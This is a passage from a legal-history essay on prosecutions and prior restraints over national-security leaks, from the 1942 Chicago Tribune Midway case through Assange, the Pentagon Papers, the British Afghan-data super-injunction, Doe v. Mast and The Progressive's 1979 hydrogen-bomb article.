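The historian Prados (2017), who published the case files for the National Security Archive, writes that Mitchell raised another problem in July. The clause punished passing on documents and notes, but prosecutors could not show that Maloney knew Johnston's information came from either.

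In his June memorandum Mitchell also wrote that harm would be hard to prove. Jurors would see a list of ships from a battle that was already over. To show them the danger, he would have to explain that Japan could infer from the list that Americans were reading its messages. He had just heard that Japan had not yet changed its code, and a trial would "certainly put every one wise to what happened".

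An assistant attorney general advised Biddle in late July to drop the case, but Biddle announced on August 7 that a grand jury in Chicago, a panel of citizens who decide whether the evidence justifies a trial, would investigate. Historians disagree about which charges the government was still pursuing. Prados finds that the department had by then given up the espionage charge against Johnston and was pursuing the paper for bypassing the censors, while Carlson describes a grand jury weighing charges against Johnston, Maloney and the company.

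### What the jurors heard

Mitchell called twelve witnesses over four working days: seven naval officers and five journalists. Johnston appeared voluntarily on August 18. The transcript, *In re Investigation of Chicago Tribune* (1942), records another version of his story. He told the jurors that he had worked out most of the Japanese fleet himself. He said Japan had only five large carriers left, so he had listed the four biggest in the striking force. He saw nothing mysterious about the three groups, because any sensible admiral would keep slow troopships away from his fast ships. He said he had taken only a few names from the scrap of paper, because he did not know how to spell them. Sailors "do not leave secret signals lying about", he said, and he had assumed that his editors would send the article to the censors. He ended by saying that he had a son in the Australian army and that "there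 is such a thing as intent".

Mitchell did not believe Johnston. The order of the ships and the repeated errors matched Nimitz's message so closely that Johnston would have needed an extraordinary memory to reproduce them without a copy. Jurors who agreed with Mitchell still had to be told why a copied list of ships was dangerous. Navy codebreakers were due to explain this on August 19, but King withdrew them at the last minute.

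The jurors received no explanation of the secret or the damage, and they refused to indict anyone. When Johnston walked into the *Tribune*'s newsroom, the staff stood and cheered, according to Time's *Mystery in Chicago*.

Knox later told Mitchell that the Navy had just broken the Japanese code again and was using it in current operations. Japan had modified the code shortly after the article appeared, but it did so every few months, and Carlson finds no connection. Japan kept the same basic system, which Americans called JN-25, until the end of the war. The article therefore seems to have done no damage, though some luck was involved. A ship carrying Japanese diplomats and civilians home left New York on June 18. FBI agents established that the embassy staff had seen only *The New York Times*, which had not carried the *Tribune*'s reports, but another group of about 500 included people who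 had not been confined and could have read any newspaper.

The prosecution probably created a greater risk than the article did, and King understood this better in August than he had in June. The case kept the story in the news for two more months. After it collapsed, Congressman Elmer Holland, who was attacking the *Tribune*, said publicly that the Navy had broken Japan's code.

The Navy punished Johnston without a trial. It revoked his press credentials, so he never covered combat again, and King blocked the medal that Johnston's commanders had recommended for him.

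The grand jury's records stayed sealed for 74 years. Carlson and several historical organizations sued for them. The government admitted that it no longer had any reason to keep them secret, but argued that judges had no power to release them. A divided appeals court rejected that argument in *Carlson v. United States* (Wood, 2016), and the transcripts became public that December.

### Evidence that gives away the secret

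King's decision shows a problem that arises whenever harm is in dispute. Prosecutors have to persuade jurors, who know nothing about a program, that disclosing part of it could damage the country, and the best witnesses are the people who run the program. If the secret is still valuable, their testimony confirms the published story and adds to it. They can speak more freely once the secret is lost, but by then the prosecution can protect only future secrets.

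Since 1980, the Classified Information Procedures Act has let judges decide before trial which secrets the evidence will reveal, and approve unclassified summaries in place of some documents. This gives prosecutors more control than Mitchell had, but they must still convince a jury, and the accused can challenge their witnesses. Nearly thirty years after Congress passed the law, fear of exposing more secrets still helped end the AIPAC case.

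Congress had already tried to make cases easier to prove for one kind of secret. Section 798 of the U.S. Code (2017), which dates from 1950, covers classified information about codes, codebreaking equipment and communications intelligence. It also covers the contents of foreign messages, if the person who discloses them knows that they came from such work. It applies to anyone who "publishes" the information, and the maximum sentence is ten years. Prosecutors must prove that the accused acted knowingly and willfully, but not that they meant to injure the United States or had reason to expect harm. The House committee that approved the bill saw the need to prove intent as a weakness of the older law.

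Congress kept the section narrow. The committee declined to ban the publication of all classified information, and it removed a proposal to punish newspapers for printing the U.S. government's own coded messages. The American Society of Newspaper Editors supported the resulting section.

It is doubtful that Johnston and Maloney would have been convicted under section 798, since neither seems to have known that the list came from codebreaking. An indictment would also have revealed the codebreaking to Japan. Harm might still be disputed in a prosecution under section 798. The congressional committees wrote that the classification must in fact serve national security, which suggests that a defendant could ask a jury to decide whether the information deserved to be secret. Government witnesses would then have to explain why it did.

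Officials have mostly used section 798 as a threat. In 1971 Justice White, in *New York Times v. United States*, listed it among the laws that might apply to newspapers after publication. The Los Angeles Times' *Searching for Security, Casey Fires at the Press* reported in 1986 that nobody had ever used it against the media. It also reported that CIA director William Casey had recently threatened *The Washington Post* with it and warned the writers of two forthcoming books.

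The *Post* had a story about Ivy Bells, a Navy operation to tap Soviet undersea cables. Ronald Pelton, a former employee of the National Security Agency, had already sold the secret to the Soviet Union, so it was now being kept mainly from Americans. The *Post* held the story after President Reagan telephoned its chairwoman, Katharine Graham. Then James Polk of NBC News mentioned Ivy Bells on the air, and the *Post* published two days later. Casey asked the Justice Department to consider charging Polk, but it never charged him, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Intelligent communication*. Twenty years later a magazine editor, Gabriel Schoenfeld, called for charges under section 798 against *The New York Times* over its story on warrantless eavesdropping, but none followed. As of 2023, Mulligan and Elsea knew of no such prosecution under this section or any other.

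### The charges against Assange

Assange's prosecutors had little reason to worry about revealing secrets, because the documents had been on the internet for years. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables. *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and other newspapers worked from the same files. A military court sentenced Manning to 35 years in prison, which President Obama later shortened. His Justice Department did not charge Assange. Officials could not see how to prosecute him for publishing secrets without exposing newspapers to the same charge, a difficulty they called the "New York Times problem."

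The Trump administration was less deterred. In April 2019 British police arrested Assange in London, and prosecutors in Virginia unsealed a charge of conspiring to break into a government computer. In May they added seventeen counts under the Espionage Act. One alleged a conspiracy, seven concerned obtaining the files, and six concerned Manning's disclosures to him. The other three were solely for publishing files that named people who had secretly helped the United States.

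Press freedom groups saw the case as an attack on ordinary reporting. Prosecutors cited a list of documents that WikiLeaks hoped to receive, its encouragement of Manning to send more, and its efforts to hide her identity. Investigative reporters also ask for documents, press sources for more and protect those sources' identities, so a legal theory that worked against Assange could work against them. In 2022 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and three other newspapers that had published the cables urged the government to drop the case.

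Prosecutors replied that Assange was not a journalist and had done things responsible journalists do not do. They alleged that he had agreed to help Manning crack a password so that she could log in to a military computer under another name. They also accused him of endangering informants in Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere by posting their names, which the newspapers had generally removed. In 2021 a British judge, Vanessa Baraitser, largely accepted this argument and found that his conduct went beyond journalism. She refused to extradite him only because of the risk that he would kill himself, and a higher court overturned that refusal.

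The alleged plan to crack a password is the best evidence that the case was about helping a source obtain files. But only the computer charge depended on it, and that charge carried at most five years in prison, while each Espionage Act count carried up to ten. Manning already had access to the databases, so a cracked password would mainly have made her harder to trace. The three publication counts did not require any help to a source. Prosecutors may well have chosen Assange because he behaved differently from most reporters, but the crimes they charged would also cover what reporters normally do.

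### A conviction without a precedent

In May 2024 the High Court in London allowed Assange to appeal against extradition, partly over whether a foreigner could rely on the First Amendment in an American court. On June 26, under a deal with prosecutors, he pleaded guilty in a federal court on the Pacific island of Saipan to one Espionage Act count of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defense information. Prosecutors dropped the computer charge and the three counts for publication alone. The judge, Ramona Manglona, sentenced him to the 62 months he had already spent in a British prison, and he flew home to Australia.

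Assange told Manglona that he had believed the First Amendment protected his work, but accepted that he would have had difficulty winning on that ground. She did not have to decide whether he was right, because a judge accepting a guilty plea mainly checks that the defendant understands it and that the facts support it. The plea also left nothing to appeal, so there was no appeals court ruling on the question to bind the courts below. If Assange had gone to trial in Virginia and lost, the appeals court that upheld Samuel Morison's conviction in 1988 would probably have had to decide whether the First Amendment protects someone who solicits and publishes secrets.

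No jury tested the government's claims of harm. At the hearing, Manglona noted that the government had identified no individual victim.

Reporters can therefore still argue that the Constitution protects them, but the Assange case showed that prosecutors can bring such charges and that a publisher can spend five years in prison while the courts consider extradition. Prosecutors are not known to have charged an American reporter or news outlet with publishing secrets in 2025. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of a *Washington Post* reporter as part of a case against a government contractor, and officials said she was not a target. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under section 793, and they charged Assange in the ninth year.

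## The Pentagon Papers case, 1971

In June 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. Justice William Brennan could find no earlier case in which the federal government had sought such an order, called a prior restraint, against a newspaper. The Supreme Court refused the request by six votes to three. Officials have rarely asked for a prior restraint since, although the justices never agreed on what the government would have to prove to get one.

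### How the study got out

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered the study in 1967. According to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to the Court Opinion*, thirty-six people worked on it for more than a year and filled forty-seven volumes with about 3,000 pages of analysis and 4,000 pages of documents. The Top Secret study showed that several presidents had misled the public about the war.

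The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked for the Pentagon, held a copy of the study. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had helped write it, had come to oppose the war. In October 1969 he began carrying volumes out in his briefcase and photocopying them at night with a former colleague, Anthony Russo. He tried to persuade members of Congress to release the study, but none would.

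Ellsberg let the *Times* reporter Neil Sheehan read the Pentagon Papers but not copy them, and Sheehan copied them while Ellsberg was away. The Intercept (2023) describes a confidential memo in which Sheehan admitted to his editors that he had lied to his source. HISTORY.com's *Pentagon Papers* (2011) instead reports that Ellsberg gave the *Times* a copy in March 1971.

The *Times* then worked on the papers in secret for three months. It did not ask the government for comment, so officials had no chance to go to court before the first article appeared.

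### From June 13 to June 30

| Date | *The New York Times* | *The Washington Post* |
|---|---|---|
| June 13 | Publishes its first article, on a Sunday | |
| June 14 | Refuses a request from the attorney general, John Mitchell, to stop | |
| June 15 | Judge Murray Gurfein in New York temporarily forbids further articles | |
| June 18 | Gurfein hears evidence | Begins publishing; Judge Gerhard Gesell in Washington declines to stop it |
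| June 19 | Gurfein rules for the paper, but an appeals judge keeps the ban in place | An appeals court imposes a temporary ban |
| June 21 | | Gesell opens a hearing at 8 a.m. and rules for the paper before 5 p.m. |
| June 22 | An appeals court hears the case | An appeals court hears the case |
| June 23 | The appeals court sends the case back to Gurfein for more hearings | The appeals court rules for the paper |
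| June 24 | The paper appeals to the Supreme Court | The government asks the Supreme Court to keep the ban |
| June 25 | The Supreme Court takes the case and continues the ban | The Supreme Court takes the case and continues the ban |
| June 26 | Lawyers argue both cases together | Lawyers argue both cases together |
| June 30 | The Supreme Court lifts the ban | The Supreme Court lifts the ban |

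The orders stopped the *Times* from publishing the study for fifteen days, but other newspapers printed parts of it. Ellsberg hid from the FBI and sent them portions, starting with the *Post*. *The Boston Globe* published its portion on June 22. The government won temporary orders against the *Globe* and one other paper, but still more papers published theirs.

### The troopship exception

The leading precedent was *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near's weekly paper had accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters, and a judge shut it down under a state law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. The Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that press freedom was mainly meant to prevent restraints before publication, and that a publisher who abused that freedom could be punished afterwards.

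Hughes allowed a few exceptions, including obscenity and incitement to violence. He wrote that nobody would question that a government at war might prevent publication of the "sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". An enemy who reads a troopship's sailing date can sink it within days, and prosecuting the publisher afterward would not undo the deaths.

Near's paper had revealed no military secrets, so the Court's remark about troopships was an aside and did not bind later courts. The Court had never applied it to a military secret before 1971.

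### A short opinion and nine long ones

The U.S. Supreme Court's unsigned opinion in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), about a page long, held that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against it and that the government has a "heavy burden" to justify one. Gurfein, Gesell and the appeals court in Washington had found that the government had not met that burden, and the Court agreed.

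The Court's opinion did not explain how heavy the government's burden was or what kind or degree of harm would meet it. It also did not decide whether Congress could authorize orders blocking publication, or whether prosecutors could charge the newspapers afterwards. The only discussion of these questions is in the separate opinions, one from each justice.

Justice Hugo Black would have dismissed the government's case without hearing argument. The First Amendment says Congress shall make "no law" abridging the freedom of the press, and he took this literally. He wrote that the press must be free to publish news "whatever the source", and that "security" was too vague a word to override that freedom.

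William Douglas agreed that the First Amendment left no room for restraint. He also found no statute to support one. He read section 793 as not covering publication, partly because the Senate had defeated a version in 1917 that would have let the president ban publication. He left open whether Congress had more power over the press after declaring war, which it had never done against North Vietnam.

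Brennan accepted the troopship exception but kept it very narrow. The government had argued that publication "could", "might" or "may" cause harm, and he thought such guesses could never justify an order blocking publication. The government had to prove that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. Without that proof, a judge could not forbid publication even for a few days to study the evidence. By this test, every order in the case had been unconstitutional.

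Potter Stewart was more sympathetic to the government. He wrote that defense and diplomacy need secrecy, and that the president has the duty to protect it by running a sensible security system. He warned that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified." He believed the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret. But he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people, so he voted for the newspapers.

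Byron White and Stewart joined each other's opinions. White was confident that publication would do "substantial damage to public interests". He still refused the order, at least without a statute authorizing it, and he doubted an order would help when so many people already had the papers.

Thurgood Marshall asked who had the power to make a rule against publication. Congress had rejected a wartime ban on publication in 1917 and, in 1957, a proposal to make willful disclosure of secret information a crime. Marshall argued that a court that punished newspapers for contempt would be giving the president a power that Congress had refused him. He didn't say how much harm would justify an order, though he conceded that the president's inherent powers might justify one in some situations.

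The three dissenters complained about the rush. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that no judge in the case knew all the facts, and he declined to say who should win. He would have kept the bans in place during a full trial. He also thought it unfair that the *Times* had taken months to prepare its articles and then demanded a ruling within days. In his view, the paper should have reported the stolen documents to the authorities, a duty that "rests on taxi drivers, Justices, and the New York Times".

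John Harlan pointed out that the written arguments had reached the Court less than two hours before the hearing. He thought judges could ask only whether the subject fell within the president's power over foreign relations and whether the secretary of state or defense had personally concluded that disclosure would do irreparable harm. If both answers were yes, judges should not estimate the damage themselves. Burger and Harry Blackmun joined his opinion.

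Blackmun also wrote separately. He wanted courts to develop a standard for weighing the press's broad right to print against the government's "very narrow right" to prevent it. He had looked at some of the documents and feared that publishing them might lead to soldiers' deaths and a longer war. If it did, he wrote, the public would know whom to hold responsible.

### Counting the votes

No test of harm won five votes. Only Stewart and White signed Stewart's standard, but lawyers often treat it as the rule, with good reason. If the damage fell short of that standard, Black, Douglas and Brennan would also have refused an order, making a majority of five.

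A statute authorizing courts to block publication might have changed the result. Marshall's argument rested mostly on Congress's refusal to pass such a law. White left open whether one would be constitutional, and Stewart wrote that courts would have to decide that if Congress passed one. Together with the three dissenters, these three made six justices who might have upheld an order under a suitable law.

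The newspapers' victory did not protect them from prosecution. White wrote that he "would have no difficulty in sustaining convictions" on facts that could not justify a prior restraint. He thought section 793(e) could apply to a newspaper that merely kept the documents, and that prosecutors would not have to prove any intent to injure the United States. Stewart joined this opinion, and Burger and Blackmun broadly endorsed what it said about criminal penalties. Marshall found White's reading of the statute plausible, while Douglas rejected it. The government never charged either newspaper, so no court had to choose between White's reading and Douglas's.

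### The eleven secrets

Solicitor General Erwin Griswold argued the government's case before the Supreme Court and filed a sealed brief listing eleven items he considered too dangerous to publish. They included plans for fighting in Laos, estimates of what the Soviet Union might do, references to CIA agents, and material on communications intelligence. According to the National Security Archive, a private group that collects declassified documents, he also submitted a list of seventeen items the government had given to the appeals court in New York.

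The historian John Prados compared the brief with the documents for the National Security Archive's *Brief for the United States (Secret Portion)*. The brief's first item was the four volumes on secret peace talks, which Ellsberg had never leaked. He feared that the administration would use their release as an excuse to break off negotiations. The government told the courts that it did not know exactly which parts of the study had leaked, and the *Post* at first refused to reveal what it had, to protect its source. The courts agreed to assume that the whole study had leaked.

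Other claims in the brief were no stronger. It warned of insults to allies with troops in Vietnam, but the peace-talk volumes mention Australia, South Korea and Thailand only eight times in more than 1,000 pages, and none of the references is insulting. The only undercover CIA officer Prados could find named in the papers had left the agency. The plans for Laos dated from 1961, and the government published them in full in its own 1972 edition of the papers. It cut a footnote on Soviet weapons from one volume of that edition but left the identical note in another.

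Some of Prados's rebuttals are guesses about how foreign governments would have reacted, and he had decades of hindsight. But the government had tried to suppress volumes nobody had leaked and plans that it soon released itself, and neither point depends on a judgment about diplomacy.

The newspapers also checked some of the government's claims at the time. In *The Cynicism of Secrecy*, Bagdikian describes a closed session of the Washington appeals court that he attended as a *Post* editor. A government lawyer produced pages that he called secrets of the highest level, and supported the claim with an affidavit from the National Security Agency. George Wilson, the paper's Pentagon correspondent, whispered that he had seen the text before and asked the *Post*'s lawyer to stall. Wilson then found it in a published record of Senate hearings.

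Griswold changed his mind. In 1989 he wrote in the *Post* that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. Ben Bradlee, who edited the *Post* in 1971, said in PBS's *The Pentagon Papers* that there was "not a single matter involving national security" in the study.

White and Stewart voted for the newspapers even though they believed publication would probably do serious damage. If the tests had required only that finding, the government might well have won with a list that its own advocate later disowned. Because the tests were stricter, the justices' mistakes about the evidence did not stop publication.

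### A raid or a weapon

The Pentagon Papers were an easy case in some respects. As Douglas noted, nothing in them was more recent than 1968. They contained no technical instructions, and once several newspapers had copies, stopping one from publishing achieved little. Neither the *Times* nor the *Post* claimed that a prior restraint could never be lawful. When Stewart asked the *Times*'s lawyer, Alexander Bickel, about a disclosure that would certainly cause the deaths of a hundred young soldiers, Bickel did not defend a right to publish it.

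Suppose that a paper plans to reveal the time and place of a military raid next week, or to print a workable design for a new weapon. The opinions suggest these answers, some of them less certain than others:

| Justice | The raid | The weapon design |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Allow publication | Allow publication |
| Douglas | Allow publication, except perhaps in a declared war | Allow publication, except perhaps in a declared war |
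| Brennan | Forbid it in wartime if it would inevitably endanger the troops | Probably allow it, because someone would still have to build the weapon |
| Stewart | Forbid it if deaths were sure to follow | Unclear: the damage might be irreparable without being certain or immediate |
| White | Same as Stewart | Same as Stewart, but more willing to forbid it under a statute |
| Marshall | Unclear without a statute | Probably forbid it if a valid statute allowed the order |
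| Burger | Forbid it during a full trial | Forbid it during a full trial |
| Harlan | Forbid it if a cabinet secretary had personally found irreparable harm | The same, if the design bore on foreign relations |
| Blackmun | Probably forbid it after weighing the harm | Probably forbid it after weighing the harm |

The government would probably have won the case about the raid. The case about the design is harder because a reader would need time, money and materials to use it, so the harm would be neither inevitable nor immediate. But the harm could be far worse than the loss of a ship, and nobody could withdraw the design once it was public. Congress has authorized injunctions by statute for nuclear weapons secrets, but not for most other technical secrets. In 1979 the government used that statute to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

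Some disputes over operational secrets never reach a judge because editors agree to delay publication. In *The Press and National Security Secrets*, Hackler describes a 1975 *Times* story about American submarines that spied off the Soviet coast. Mitchell Rogovin, a CIA lawyer who had once represented Sheehan, called several times to ask the paper not to run it. The editors refused to drop the story but held it until a submarine on a mission could return to safety. Attorney General Edward Levi decided not to prosecute because a trial would reveal too many secrets.

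White observed that the government usually learns of a story too late to stop it. A newspaper that asks officials for comment gives them time to seek a court order against publication, which is more useful to them if the paper has the only copy. Ellsberg had thousands of pages to distribute, but a source in a small compartment might only be able to tell one reporter a single fact.

### The case against Ellsberg

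Ellsberg surrendered on June 28, two days before the Supreme Court ruled. Prosecutors eventually charged him and Russo with conspiracy, theft and violations of the Espionage Act, and Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison. Their trial in Los Angeles began in January 1973.

In late April prosecutors told the judge, Matthew Byrne, about a September 1971 burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. A secret White House unit had broken in to look for material to discredit Ellsberg. Byrne then revealed that John Ehrlichman, a senior aide to President Nixon, had approached him during the trial about becoming director of the FBI. In May the government admitted that an FBI wiretap had picked up Ellsberg's conversations and that it could not find the records.

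On May 11, 1973, Byrne dismissed all the charges and barred a new trial because the government's misconduct had made a fair trial impossible. The jury therefore never decided whether the leak had been a crime. If the White House had left the case to the prosecutors, Ellsberg might have gone to prison for giving newspapers a history they had a right to print.

### A secret resettlement in Britain

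British judges banned publication of an official secret for almost two years from September 2023. The High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025) sets out what happened. In early 2022 someone working for the government accidentally released a dataset on more than 33,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces. The ministry found out in August 2023, when part of the dataset appeared on Facebook, and asked for an injunction. Mr Justice Robin Knowles went further than the ministry had requested and granted a "super-injunction", which prohibited anyone who knew about the leak from revealing it or the order itself.

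While the order kept the matter secret, the government planned to bring some of the people at risk to Britain. By May 2024 it had offered relocation to about 20,000 people, at a cost of "several billion pounds", without voters knowing. The order could not stop members of Parliament from discussing the matter, but they did not know about it and so could not ask questions. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who took over the case, called the result a "scrutiny vacuum".

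He first extended the order because there was a "real risk" that publicity would lead the Taliban to the data and they would then kill or injure thousands of people. In May 2024 he decided to lift it because secrecy, though it was probably protecting the people whom Britain had agreed to move, was probably harming the larger group who would stay in Afghanistan. He also objected in principle to hiding decisions on such a scale. The Court of Appeal overruled him in July.

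The secrecy ended on July 15, 2025, after a retired civil servant reviewed the danger for the government. He concluded that the dataset was unlikely to add much to what the Taliban already knew, and that merely appearing in it was unlikely to make someone a target. Chamberlain wondered whether courts were right to give so much weight to official risk assessments. Several news organizations had known about the leak but had not reported it.

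An American newspaper would have had a much better chance of defeating the order, because Brennan and Stewart required far more than a real risk. A judge might still have protected the names for a time, since thousands of lives appeared to be in danger, but it is hard to see how the 1971 opinions could justify also hiding the resettlement program's cost and existence. In Britain, people may now discuss the leak, though the High Court's order of July 23 in *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Limited and others* (2026) still protects personal data from it.

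### Names that Americans may not publish

No American court appears to have cited national security to stop a news organization from publishing in 2025 or 2026. Judges did restrain speech for other reasons. Reason's *A New Jersey news outlet asks the courts to stop a judge's censorship* (2026) reports on a judge who put a high school student's privacy ahead of press freedom. Another judge treated the FBI's seizure of a *Washington Post* reporter's devices as a prior restraint, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

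The closest case on national security, the Fourth Circuit's *Doe v. Mast* (2026), came out of a custody dispute. The court upheld an order against the Marine lawyer Joshua Mast, his wife and his brother. Mast and his wife had adopted an Afghan girl orphaned in a military operation, and an Afghan couple who had cared for her sued the Masts under the names John and Jane Doe. The order, which a trial judge issued in 2022, prohibited the Masts from identifying the Does or their relatives to anyone who had not signed a nondisclosure agreement, because the Taliban might attack the family in Afghanistan.

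Judge Julius Richardson, writing for two of the three judges, agreed that the order was a prior restraint, since the Masts had known the names before the lawsuit, but he upheld it on April 22, 2026. He reasoned that the United States needs foreigners to help its soldiers and spies, and that they will refuse if it cannot keep their identities secret. It therefore has to protect even people who only look like collaborators, as the Does did after their evacuation from Kabul. He found the order narrow enough because the Masts could still discuss the case, and had done so on television.

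Richardson placed the order within the exceptions in *Near* and then asked whether it was the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. He cited the Pentagon Papers decision only for the government's heavy burden and did not apply Stewart's or Brennan's test. The trial judge had found that the danger to the relatives was "anything but speculative", which might have satisfied Stewart. But Brennan would surely have called the harm to the nation conjecture, because the Taliban would first have to learn the names and take revenge, and future informants would then have to hear of it and refuse to help.

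The order binds only the Masts and their representatives, and reporters who interviewed the Does had already agreed not to name them. But the Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Injunction Against Disclosing Names of Perceived Afghan Collaborators* (2026) says the ruling's logic "extends further". Government lawyers could cite the ruling against a newspaper that planned to name foreign informants, and the CIA, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency are all headquartered in the Fourth Circuit.

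The third judge, Robert King, thought the court had no power to hear the appeal yet and took no position on the order itself. The Masts appealed to the Supreme Court on August 18. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Yerushalmi, Moran and Francisco, 2026) argues that the appeals court made up the national security rationale on its own. The Does had asked for protection for their family, and the government had never claimed that naming them would harm the United States.

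## The hydrogen bomb article in The Progressive, 1979

On March 26, 1979, Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that explained in general terms how a hydrogen bomb works. As far as he knew, no American court had ever issued such an injunction against a publication. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who wrote the article, had never held a security clearance or had access to classified weapons documents. The ban lasted until September, when a newspaper printed a similar account by another amateur and the government withdrew its case.

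### Encyclopedias and factory tours

Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1978 he decided to build a model warhead to show at his lectures. Morland (2005) described how he found out what to put inside it. In January he asked a physics seminar at the University of Alabama whether anyone knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb. A student from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, offered an answer that mentioned work done there, and Morland learned that the town had a large factory for bomb components.

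He compared drawings from two encyclopedias. One drawing appeared beside an article by Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb. He also interviewed five prominent experts, "none of whom was both helpful and knew the secret." In the spring *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, gave him $500 to visit the seven factories that made the bomb's parts. He took the unclassified tours at six of them and learned everything about the factories "except what they make."

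Morland also sketched designs and showed them to people who might spot mistakes. George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had challenged his graduate students for years to work out the secret, told him that an early version would not work. In November Morland asked a Manhattan Project veteran in Los Alamos to add detail to one of the encyclopedia drawings. The man mentioned something that was missing, which helped Morland fit the rest together. By December he had a drawing he thought good enough to publish.

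Reporters often learn more by asking an expert to correct a draft than by asking for facts, but this makes it harder to say that everything in the article came from public sources. Babcock and O'Toole (1979) reported in the *Washington Post* article *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* that Energy Department officials suspected sympathetic laboratory scientists had helped Morland and other writers.

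Morland hoped that showing the bomb as a factory product would win support for disarmament. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, believed that secrecy made citizens no safer and kept them out of decisions about nuclear weapons. An amateur's success would help him prove it. Morland and the editors also saw a chance to challenge the Atomic Energy Act in court.

The government learned of the article because the magazine wanted to check it. Samuel Day, the managing editor, sent drafts out for review, and one reached Rathjens, who urged the magazine not to publish it and then sent it to Washington. Day also sent a copy to the Department of Energy, which received it on February 27, 1979, with a letter asking officials to verify its technical accuracy. According to the findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the department told the editors that parts of the article were secret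 and offered to help rewrite them. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order, and the government sued the next day. In 1971, *The New York Times* had avoided a lawsuit before publication by not telling officials its plans.

### Secret from the moment it exists

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and kept the Manhattan Project's tight controls on information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The act calls the protected information Restricted Data, which the 1954 version defines as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that officials have declassified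 or removed from the category.

Information is ordinarily classified only when an official decides to classify it, but data that fits this definition is secret until an official releases it. The definition does not mention who produced the data or how, so on this reading a hobbyist who works out part of a weapon design at home has created a secret that he may not publish. Lawyers call such information "born classified". While the suit was under way, James Goodale, who had been the *Times*'s chief lawyer during the Pentagon Papers case, pointed out in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that the government did not need to show that anyone had classified the material in Morland's article or leaked it to him.

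The government did need to show something about the publisher's state of mind, because Section 2274 of the act forbids disclosing Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or to give an advantage to any foreign nation. Section 2280, which Congress added in 1954, allows the government to seek an order against a person who has violated the act or is about to. Once the government shows this, a court may grant "a permanent or temporary injunction, restraining order, or other order." The clause does not specify how serious or how certain the harm must be, so any such requirement has to come from the First Amendment.

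Before 1979, officials had got what they wanted from publishers by asking. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear program, objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb in *Scientific American*. The magazine stopped its presses, changed the text and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. Hans Bethe, the Nobel laureate in physics who wrote that article, later became the government's leading scientific witness against Morland.

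In 1979 a classification director and an assistant secretary decided that Morland's article contained Restricted Data. Under current rules, set out in the Department of Energy's *Can information generated by private entities*, only the secretary or deputy secretary may make that decision about privately produced information. They must do so in writing and publish a notice, which need not reveal any details.

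### Warren's reasons

The only federal judge in Madison, where *The Progressive* had its office, was a friend of the magazine and stepped aside. Judge Warren took the case and temporarily stopped publication on March 9. He said he would have to think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda. After reading the article and many sworn statements, he granted a preliminary injunction, to last until a full trial.

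The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers decision. Warren replied that the Pentagon Papers were a history of events at least three years old, and that the government had shown little in 1971 beyond possible embarrassment. He said the "most vital difference" was that Congress had passed a statute covering the information in the magazine's article.

Warren's point about embarrassment misdescribes the earlier case, since two of the justices who sided with the newspapers had expected real damage. His argument from the statute was stronger, because several justices had left open whether a statute would change the result. He also held that he could have issued the order without the statute, because the article met Stewart's test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. If that is right, a judge could also stop an article on a dangerous technology that no statute mentions.

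Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys." He did not think Morland had written a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the work takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. Only five countries had the weapon twenty-six years after the first American test, and one of the government's experts had sworn that they took between two and nine years to get from an ordinary atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Warren thought the delay was worth protecting even if other countries would eventually build the weapon, and he noted that Hitler's V-1 and V-2 missiles had come too late to change the Second World War.

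He then weighed the risk of wrongly stopping the article against the risk of wrongly allowing it. The first mistake would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct it. The second "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. He added that the public did not need the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren never estimated how likely the second mistake was to lead to disaster, which weakens his comparison. If the possible harm is the end of human life, almost any chance of it will outweigh a magazine article. He found only that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster and "could materially reduce" the time required. Yet he concluded that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage", even though a country would still need years of work after reading it. In 1971,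 Brennan had rejected restraints based on what publication "could" do. But the troopship exception was designed for harms that arrive within days, and Warren had some reason to doubt that judges should ignore a far larger harm because it would arrive slowly.

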